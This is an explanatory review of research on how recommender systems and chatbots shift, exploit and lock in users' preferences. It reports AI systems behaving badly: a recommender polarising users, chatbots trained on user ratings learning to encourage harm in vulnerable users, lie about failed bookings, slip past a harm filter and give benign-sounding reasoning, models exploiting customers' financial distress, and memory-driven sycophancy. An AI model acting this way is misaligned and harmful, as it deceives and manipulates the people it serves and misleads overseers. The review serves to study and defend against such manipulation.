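*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) includes a diagram of the chain of causes that steering requires. In the simplest version, a recommendation affects the user's recorded clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. This version leaves out the user's interests, which the system can't observe directly. Alice and Bob, for example, may both click on three articles about student politics, Alice because she follows politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs.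 Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about the national government.

Adding interests to the diagram creates a second route to the reward:

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

User tampering means earning reward by changing users' interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it learnable if the system can influence a user's interests and would gain by doing so. A trained policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training if recommendations had no effect on interests. Researchers can check this in a simulation by switching the effect off and training again, but nobody can do that with real people.

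This route is hard to remove by design. A recommender has to record clicks to learn anything, and clicks depend on users' interests. One proposed solution is to build a separate model of what each user likes and reward the system for the engagement that this model predicts, so that changing the real user does not increase the system's reward. But if a user becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, the model will be out of date and the system will keep showing her too little political content.

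To see whether an algorithm would use the second route, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. The simulation assumed that showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This rule simplifies a finding from social media research that heavy exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan.

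They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much total reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. With left-wing users, it learned a strategy in three phases:

- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings.
- In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them.
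- In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often.

The system did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users did not become polarised in this simulation, and the system only showed them what they already liked. The same phases occurred with simulated users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

A much cruder recommender earned a similar total reward. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced policies that polarised people, even though a policy not designed to do so performed about as well. The result is also somewhat reassuring, since a company might lose little by ruling out the polarising policy. But the comparison is imperfect because the crude recommender also polarised people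 a little, as ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Before releasing a recommender, a company could try to predict how it will change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using the records that recommenders already keep.

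Researchers can forecast how a new recommender would shift users' preferences by testing it on many simulated users. They first train a model on which items past users saw and which of those they chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences and predicts her next choice. For each simulated user, the software generates the new recommender's first set of recommendations, simulates her choice, adds it to her history and repeats the process.

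Some of those shifts will be harmless, so the next step is to decide which ones to worry about. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that seem unlikely to cause trouble and treat large departures from them as a warning, rather than trying to define a bad shift. In one safe shift, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In another, they change as they would have under a recommender that picked items at random.

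The measure works by judging the same items from several points of view. Suppose a woman who used to watch cooking videos now watches mostly angry political clips. The clips score highly by her present preferences but poorly by her original ones. If a random feed would have left her fond of cooking, they score poorly by that standard too. The penalised system therefore tries to maximise a sum:

score = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by random-feed preferences

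Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who behave more predictably when their preferences lie in certain areas. Predictable users are easier to please, so a system gains by shifting users' preferences into those areas. The table gives average totals when the researchers knew exactly how the users' preferences would change.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
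|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the most engagement, but the items it recommended had no value by the users' original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The short-sighted recommender achieved more engagement than that without any penalty, so a company that cares only about engagement would have no reason to adopt the long-horizon version with the penalty.

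A real company would have to rely on a learned model of its users. The learned model gave one unpenalised long-horizon recommender a combined score of 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. It was much more accurate for the penalised version, estimating 15.15 against a true 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, so it could help a company choose between recommenders. It would be less useful for deciding whether a single recommender is safe, because its largest error was to overestimate the score of the most harmful one.

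### Whether a random feed is a fair baseline

Any claim that a system changed someone depends on what she would have been like without it. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare her with a version of herself who could see all the available content and make up her own mind about it. Since no such person exists, they use a random feed as the baseline, which at least is not optimised for any goal.

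But a random feed still influences people. It reflects the catalogue, which will contain plenty of outrage if creators have learned that outrage attracts views. In the simulation, the random feed also moved users' preferences, roughly in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. A random feed is also a poor model of life without a recommender, because few people would keep watching random videos for long. They would search, ask friends or do something else.

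Even an accurate estimate of what people's tastes would be without the system might be the wrong standard, because those tastes would still come from advertising, habit and the people they know. If good recommendations lead someone to discover jazz, she has moved away from that baseline, and the system incurs a penalty just as it would if she had drifted into conspiracy theories.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They compare eight possible goals for a system whose users' preferences can change, and find that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. Even serving a person's original preferences can go wrong. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry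 and keep him there. The most cautious goal allows a policy only if every version of the user would find it at least as good as doing nothing. In some of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this standard.

The random feed is therefore more defensible as a way to flag changes for review than as a training target. If people's preferences under a new recommender end up far from where a random feed would have taken them, someone should look at what changed. Training a system to stay close to the random feed would discourage helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Messaging apps have a simpler comparison, a group that receives no messages, as in the Fitbit trial. A social media feed can't easily use the same comparison, because people given an empty feed would have no service to use.

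### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up from vulnerable users

A system can also increase its reward without changing anyone, by learning which users will reward behaviour that others would reject. It does not need to plan far ahead to do this, because the reward can come immediately.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that is now well out of date. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They used four settings:

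| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Apparent success, or no mention of the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
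| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model had safety training and seldom behaved badly except in the advice setting and, to some extent, on political questions, where it already tended to agree. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of retraining. Google's larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also began to behave much worse.

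In this first test, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded harm, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded sensible advice. A vulnerable minority, whose background descriptions made them seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so when the descriptions did not explicitly call anyone gullible.

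Simple arithmetic helps to explain why such a small group is enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the average rating by 0.5 among vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, and lowers it by 0.5 among the rest. A chatbot that gave it to everyone would lower its overall average by 0.48. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can give it only to vulnerable users and raise the average by 0.01. That gain is tiny, but nothing else in the reward offsets it. Personalisation therefore removes the protection that vulnerable users would otherwise get from other users' disapproval.

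One of the two main safeguards Williams and colleagues tried was mixing conventional safety examples into each round of retraining. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but they improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard had worked. The tests were a poor guide in any case, since the trained chatbot scored the same as the original when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

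The other safeguard was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before retraining. This often helped. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler behaviour. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the obvious cases, but the borderline conversations it missed were enough to teach the chatbot to behave harmfully.

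The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as for the user's own good, so a developer who read it might not notice a problem. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Rewarding the chatbot over as many as ten turns did not make it significantly more harmful than rewarding it over one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective. So far, their results support only the conclusion that immediate approval is enough to teach a model to single people out.

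### Newer models that exploit what customers disclose

More recent models can recognise a vulnerable person and use that knowledge against her when a company gives them a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, as customer service assistants. They first asked each model which of two options it would recommend, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher, then told it to get the customer to take the other one. Some customers mentioned a difficulty, such as being very short of money, and others said the opposite.

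Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used a customer's distress or lack of money to do so. In one case, the assistant recommended the smaller voucher because money was tight. Among the nine open models, such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points more common when customers said they were short of money than when they said money was no problem. The difference for anxious customers was 6.7 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less often than those who said they knew it well.

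GPT-6.1-sol was the exception. It pushed the company's option in no more than 2.1% of replies, whatever its instructions, while the three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies when simply told to. Greater ability therefore does not make this behaviour unavoidable.

This test shows that many current models already have the skill that the older chatbot had to learn, but it doesn't repeat the 2024 experiment, because its models were following instructions, not learning from ratings. It also casts doubt on using language models as judges. Without special training, they averaged at most 62% accuracy in identifying exploitative replies, when guessing would have given 50%. Smaller models that the researchers trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on types of vulnerability they had not seen in training.

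### Evidence from real users

The main objection to the learning experiments is that the researchers decided how their simulated users would behave. Krueger and colleagues say that their news simulation produces shifts by construction. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their users to become more partisan whenever they saw content from the other side. Williams and colleagues chose which users would reward harmful advice. These experiments are good evidence that common learning methods can find and exploit a weakness in users if it exists, but they can't establish how often it exists in real people or how strong it is.

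The size of the effect matters a great deal. In the worked example, a single message raised the reward from every later message by 60%. If it raised the reward by only 1%, from 0.5 to 0.505, steering would not increase the total reward until the 62nd message, and the software would struggle to detect the effect among the other reasons people open messages. Most measured effects of personalised persuasion are closer to this weaker case. Williams and colleagues reply that it is enough for a small minority of users to be vulnerable. This is a good answer where a model can identify those users and gets an immediate reward for exploiting them. It is less convincing for slow changes in preference.

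Existing commercial trials don't show whether a system chooses better messages or makes people more responsive, because Twitter and LinkedIn measured visits and opened notifications, which rise in both cases. To separate the two, a company could randomly assign users to a short-horizon or long-horizon recommender for several months, then show both groups the same items and compare what they choose.

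The evidence on chatbots goes beyond Meta's test with heart reactions and the GPT-4o episode, neither of which shows a model learning to pick out vulnerable people.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined whether real users reward the kind of behaviour Williams and colleagues worried about. They used software to classify conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without reading users' data themselves. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, let the chatbot make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner a message the chatbot had written. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled.

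In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words, and these conversations often contained signs of regret. A company can evidently use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but high ratings may also reward harm that goes unnoticed.

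Under this condition, training a chatbot on ratings would reward such behaviour, but that isn't evidence that Claude learned it this way. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some may have been right to want a direct answer. The share of risky conversations in the rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this was due to the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

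They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite risky replies, and checked which ones the reward model scored highest. Selecting those replies did not much change the share that were risky. Training on such scores would probably be safer than training on raw thumbs-up ratings, but it would not remove risky behaviour that a chatbot already had.

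## How users become locked into patterns inferred from their past

Behavioural lock-in is a state in which a user keeps to a pattern because a system, acting on past data, makes leaving it unlikely or difficult. This can happen even when the system gains nothing from it. For example, an exercise app may have stopped sending morning messages to a woman who has since become receptive to them. A habit that she keeps because she likes it is not lock-in, however well the software predicts it.

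Lock-in can come about in at least four ways, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The software stops testing its estimate of the user | It hardly ever sends some option, yet the user responds well when researchers send it at random |
| The choices on offer narrow | In a randomised experiment, people with personalised recommendations see and choose a smaller range than people with general ones |
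| The user's habits or tastes adapt | Her new behaviour continues after the system that caused it is gone |
| The user can't take her profile elsewhere | More people switch to a rival service when they can bring their profile with them |

Repetitive behaviour alone is weak evidence for any of these. Someone who listens only to true-crime podcasts may have seen everything else on offer and preferred true crime.

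### An estimate that the software stops testing

Suppose an app has two messages. The user responds to the better one 50% of the time and to the worse one 30% of the time, but the software doesn't know this. It starts with a uniform prior for each message, which means that it treats every response rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The formula from the reminder trial then becomes, for n showings and k responses:

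estimate = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Both estimates therefore start at 0.5. The app first sends each message twice, then always sends the one with the higher estimate.

The better message has one chance in four of failing both times (0.5 × 0.5). If it does, its estimate falls to (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 0.25. If the worse message got one response from its two showings, its estimate is 0.5, so the app sends that message from then on. Over time this estimate falls towards its true value of 0.3, which is still higher than 0.25. The better message's estimate can't recover because the app has stopped sending it.

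The app may try the better message again if the worse one fails often enough for its estimate to drop to 0.25 too. After the better message has failed twice, the probability that the two estimates will become equal at some point is about 77%, mostly because the worse message often fails on its first two showings as well. In the other 23% of cases, the app sends the user the worse message for as long as she keeps the app. She responds to about 30 of every 100 messages, when she could have responded to 50.

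An engineer who checked the app's predictions against its records would not find the mistake. The software predicts a response rate of about 30% for the message it sends, and the actual rate matches. Its error is in its estimate for the message it doesn't send, which is based on only two observations.

Exploration corrects this. Suppose the app chooses between the two messages at random one time in ten. It then sends the better message about once in every 20 messages, even while that message looks worse. If the user responds the first time, the estimate for that message rises to 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4, and overtakes the other. The better message has a 75% chance of overtaking within two of these extra showings. Once it is ahead, the app loses only about one response per hundred messages by continuing to explore.

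At one message a day, however, the first extra showing takes 20 days on average. Thompson sampling is faster. Even if the worse message's rate of 0.3 were given in advance, it would still send the better message about a third of the time after that message had failed twice.

That advantage disappears when the software has a lot of data and the user then changes. Suppose a woman responds to 5 of 50 morning messages over the winter, but by spring she would respond to half of new ones. If the app treats a 30% success rate for evening messages as certain, Thompson sampling will try a morning message about once in 1,800 messages, or once in five years at one message a day. Software that gave less weight to old results, or always did a minimum amount of exploration, would detect the change much sooner.

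### Recommendations that create their own evidence

People tend to choose from the top of the list that a shop or video service shows them. If a woman watches three crime dramas from the top of her home page, she may love crime drama, or she may have picked the first thing that looked tolerable. A recommender that treats these choices as evidence of her taste will show her more crime drama, and her next choices will seem to confirm it. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this problem algorithmic confounding, because the system is meant to learn what people like from choices that its own recommendations have already influenced.

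They studied the consequences by simulating communities of 100 users. New items arrived at every step, and each user chose one based on how much she expected to like it and how high it was in the list. To be chosen over the first item, the tenth had to appeal to her about six times as much. The users' tastes never changed, so any change in their behaviour had to come from the recommendations.

The team measured how alike two users had become:

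overlap = items both users chose ÷ items either user chose

Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person the recommender considered most similar. They measured the pair's overlap by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number of different items chosen between them. If two people each chose ten items and four were the same, their overlap would be 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. The researchers then compared each pair's overlap with what it would have been under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

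When the team trained the recommenders only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained them at every step on the latest choices, the overlap rose past the ideal level and kept rising, but users did not get correspondingly more value from what they chose. This happened with all four realistic recommenders, including one based on popularity and one based on friends' choices. Users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's, which suggests that people with unusual tastes lose most.

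The simulation supports the claim that retraining can push someone towards the pattern of the people she most resembles. Overlap between users is not quite lock-in, though, because two people can make identical choices and both still enjoy a wide range.

Algorithmic confounding can also outlast the recommender that caused it. Companies often test a new recommender by checking whether it predicts users' past choices. Chaney and colleagues point out that this favours recommenders similar to the old one, which influenced those choices. One remedy is to weight the data to correct for the influence of past recommendations. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, weighting made users' choices less alike and more valuable to them.

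### Loops that also change the user's interests

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled users' interests as changing too. They use "filter bubble" for when a system shows a limited range of items, and "echo chamber" for when a user's interest in an item grows or shrinks because she keeps seeing it. They call a feedback loop degenerate if it can move her interests without limit away from where they began.

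Their simulated user saw five of 100 items at each step and was more likely to click on those that interested her. For many items, a click made her a little more interested and ignoring the item made her a little less so. For others, these effects were reversed. The team compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. With four of them, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five. The fifth picked items at random, and it also pushed her interests towards extremes, though much more slowly.

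A recommender that had perfect information about the user's current interests changed them faster than bandits that had to learn them. Adding a little randomness to that recommender sped up the change, because it led it to show items whose appeal grew even faster. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the change. Exploration therefore reliably corrects untested estimates, but it may not help when seeing an item changes how much the user likes it. Steadily adding new items worked better. When the catalogue grew in proportion to time, the bandits no longer drove the user's interests to extremes, but the recommender with perfect information still did.

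The result depends heavily on the assumption that seeing an item makes a user more interested in it. In a simpler version of the model, each showing multiplies a user's interest in an item by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, ten showings raise an interest of 1 to about 2.6, and it continues to grow. If k is −0.1 because the user gets bored, ten showings reduce it to about 0.35. Duolingo's experience with repeated reminders fits the second case better. The simulation therefore describes what can happen with items that people like more as they see them more, which may include a favourite presenter but probably not a reminder to practise Spanish.

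### A field experiment with podcasts

Spotify tested in a 2019 experiment whether personalised recommendations narrow what people choose. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, they all saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, software chose the ten using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country.

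Personalisation increased listening by 28.9%, from about 7.7 to 9.9 podcast plays per 100 users. To measure variety, the team looked at how each person's listening was spread over Spotify's 13 podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime:

diversity = −(sum over categories of share × ln share)

Someone who listens to a single category has a diversity score of 0, while a nine-to-one split between two categories scores 0.33 and an even split scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average diversity was 11.5% lower with personalised recommendations. Listeners also became about 6% more different from one another, whereas users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation became more alike.

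The 11.5% fall may overstate how much personalisation narrowed each listener's choices, because 36% more people tried a podcast with the personalised shelf, and these extra listeners may have had narrower interests. Holtz and colleagues therefore separately estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found that their diversity fell too. But they had to guess who those people were from age, gender and account age. When they included everyone and scored non-listeners as 0, average diversity rose by 21%, because listening to one kind of podcast was an expansion for someone who had never played one.

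The narrowing faded in the weeks after the experiment, as the differences between the groups shrank quickly and some disappeared. During the experiment, diversity had been 3.3% lower even in parts of the app without the personalised shelf, which hints that people's own searches had changed, but this difference also faded. These results show no sign of a lasting change in taste, although later comparisons are less informative because Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May.

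The experiment didn't test a full feedback loop, because Spotify fixed each person's recommendations in advance and removed the shelf once they had played or followed a podcast. It measured the effect of one round of personalisation, whereas the simulations cover dozens. Results from other field experiments differ even for a single round. Holtz and colleagues cite one in which recommendations didn't change, or slightly increased, the variety of each user's choices but reduced the variety across all users.

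### Tastes that move towards what people see

A model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describes how someone's tastes might drift. It represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature, such as how much she likes comedy or politics. Each item has a matching list. Multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the results gives her affinity for the item, which runs from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). After she sees an item, her preferences change:

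new preferences = old preferences + η × affinity × item

The model then rescales the new list so that its overall length stays at 1. The step size η determines how easily items influence her. Her preferences move towards an item she likes and away from one she dislikes, and they change little if she is indifferent to it.

Suppose her affinity for political comedy is 0.2, a mild interest, and η is 0.1. If the system shows her nothing else, her affinity rises to 0.47 after ten items, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. If she had started at −0.2, the same 30 items would have lowered her affinity to −0.96.

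A recommender in this model can get excellent ratings without ever identifying what the user likes best. It only needs to find something she mildly likes and repeat it until she loves it. The software's estimate stayed wrong in the example of the two messages, but here a poor estimate becomes correct because the software acted on it, so even a later test of her tastes would confirm it.

Dean and Morgenstern also work out how to recommend things without causing this drift. If a woman likes comedy and drama equally, a comedy pulls her preferences one way and a drama pulls them back by the same amount. If the catalogue is varied enough, a system can choose a mix of items whose pulls roughly cancel out. But it first has to estimate her preferences, and each item it shows her to do this also changes them slightly.

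This model leaves out boredom, as Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge, and nobody has measured η for real users in the way the example assumes. The model describes precisely what drift would look like, but experiments are needed to show whether it happens and how fast.

### Habit and self-control

People can also get stuck because using a service becomes a habit, even if their tastes stay the same. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, modelled habit as a stock that builds up with use:

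next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much carries over from one period to the next. A larger habit makes further use more appealing. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and someone uses an app for 100 minutes a day, which keeps her habit steady at 100. If she cuts down to 60 minutes for one period, her habit falls to 80. Even if she then returned to 100 minutes, her habit would rise only to 90 in the following period, and the weaker habit makes her less inclined to return fully. The model also includes temptation, an extra pull at the moment of use that makes people use an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

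To measure both forces, the team recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The team offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Most of the old behaviour came back as soon as the payments stopped, but about a third of the reduction lasted at first, which is good evidence of habit.

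In a separate random assignment, some participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and were usually hard to override immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept them until the end of the study. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People who were using the apps only as much as they wanted would have had little reason to restrict themselves.

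Allcott and colleagues combined these results in their model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for an average of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), they put the figure at less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32%.

A system that learns from time spent can't distinguish an hour someone planned to spend from one she had resolved not to, so it will tend to offer more of whatever she finds hardest to resist.

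The experiment can't show how much of the habit comes from personalisation, because everyone used the ordinary apps. People also form habits around television, which shows every viewer the same programmes. The estimate of 31% depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants were volunteers in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. There is strong evidence that people struggle to use these apps as they intend, but much weaker evidence that a feedback loop is the cause.

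### Experiments that changed the feed but not people's opinions

Several large studies have tested the fear that recommendations trap people in political bubbles. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Over three months, however, there was no significant change in their political knowledge, their hostility towards the other side or how polarised they were on the issues.

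In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured how much of what people saw on Facebook came from politically like-minded sources. The median American user got about half of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 15% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. But only about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics.

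The team then reduced the share of like-minded content for some of 23,377 volunteers to 36%, compared with 54% for the others, for three months. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People partly resisted the change by becoming more likely to engage with the posts they still saw from like-minded sources.

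Critics have worried that YouTube leads users down "rabbit holes", in which each recommended video is more extreme than the last. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Some participants saw three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched and one that didn't, while others saw an even split. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. A fourth experiment, which assigned people to sequences of steady or increasing extremity, also showed little effect.

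Liu and colleagues also describe earlier research in which automated accounts started with the viewing histories of real users who watched extreme content, then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extreme history. At least in that test, a user could change her recommendations by watching different videos.

### Why switching off a feed may not undo its effects

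These results are evidence against the claim that feeds rapidly radicalise ordinary users. They are less informative about lock-in, because most participants in the Facebook and Instagram studies had already used the platforms for years. If a feed influences users mostly when they first join, removing it later may have little effect.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in an experiment with 4,965 American X users in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned participants to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, the team could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

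Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these views, even though about three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

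The accounts people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists. At the end, 11.7% of people who switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed, where people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had not. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts.

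This is the most convincing field evidence that a feed can have lasting effects, but nobody in the experiment spent seven weeks with the algorithm on and then several with it off. The team infers that the effects would last from people who had chosen the algorithmic feed, or left it on by default, before the study began. Those people may differ from users who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. The algorithm also showed more conservative content to Democrats as well as to Republicans and independents, so some users got a new pattern from the feed and kept it, rather than being confined to their past.

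An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is also the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. Smaller effects could matter if they accumulate. A change of 0.02 every three months would be too small to detect in a three-month trial but would add up to 0.4 over five years. No experiment has shown that such effects accumulate, and they could just as well level off or reverse, as the effects of Spotify's podcast shelf did. A null result for the average user can also hide a strong effect on a small group, although Nyhan and colleagues found no clear differences by ideology, digital literacy or how much like-minded content people had seen before.

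The results of feed experiments also depend on what researchers change. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how those people felt about the other party. Seeing mostly posts they agree with may affect people's attitudes less than seeing mostly contemptuous ones.

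### Chatbots that remember

Many chatbots now store notes about users and retrieve them in later conversations. This saves users from explaining their circumstances every time, but an old remark can also influence the answer to a new question. A woman who once asked for cautious investments because she was about to buy a house may get cautious advice about her pension, even though she is 30 years from retirement.

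Three benchmarks from 2026 examine whether memory makes chatbots more sycophantic. *PersistBench* offers the clearest comparison. Five models answered 200 questions with and without stored memories about the user, and all five were substantially less sycophantic without them. Even then, they failed about 30% of the time, but that figure may be too high, in which case the test understates the effect of memory. The language model that judged the replies could see the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted a reply as pandering to a belief that the chatbot had never seen.

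*Recalling Too Well* (2026) used generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, and measured how often chatbots departed from the correct answer. Chatbots that used a memory system were more sycophantic than those that reread the earlier conversation. Much of the increase came from the step in which software extracts notes from the conversation. A likely reason is that a note such as "the user believes vitamin C cures colds" keeps the belief but loses the doubts and corrections that surrounded it.

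A chatbot can't safely ignore all its memories, since it might forget a user's nut allergy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a chatbot can tell when a stored belief, preference or decision should guide its answer and when it should set the memory aside, limit it or update it. Relying on an outdated memory resembles the problem of the untested estimate, because in both cases the software treats an old observation as a fact about the present. Unlike a reminder app, though, a chatbot can easily ask whether she still wants to avoid risk.

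The evidence so far is mainly about whether systems agree with users' old beliefs, not whether they give users a narrower range of advice. To test for narrowing, a company could randomly switch memory off for some users for six months, then have everyone ask the same open questions, such as where to go on holiday or what to study. If the users with memory got suggestions that clustered around what they had said months earlier, and took them, that would be lock-in. It would also matter whether they were happier with the suggestions, because a good adviser who knows someone well also leaves out many options.

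### The cost of starting again elsewhere

Memory also gives people a reason to stay with a service they might otherwise leave. A new chatbot has no record of a user's job, health or family, and a new video app has no history from which to predict what she likes. If she can't transfer her profile, she loses any benefit it gave her, and that loss may grow the longer she stays. Data portability rules aim to reduce it.

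The value of a persuasion profile varies widely. It is small when an app only chooses among a few messages, because a new app could learn within a few weeks which of two reminders works better. Most measured gains from personalised persuasion are also small, so a user who leaves an exercise app loses little by giving up her profile.

The podcast experiment suggests a higher value for recommendations. The less personalised shelf used only gender, age and country, roughly what a new rival would know about a new user. When Spotify also used music history, 36% more people tried a podcast. A rival without that history would start at a disadvantage even if its software were just as good. However, the experiment measured the advantage to the company and did not test whether listeners would have missed the better recommendations.

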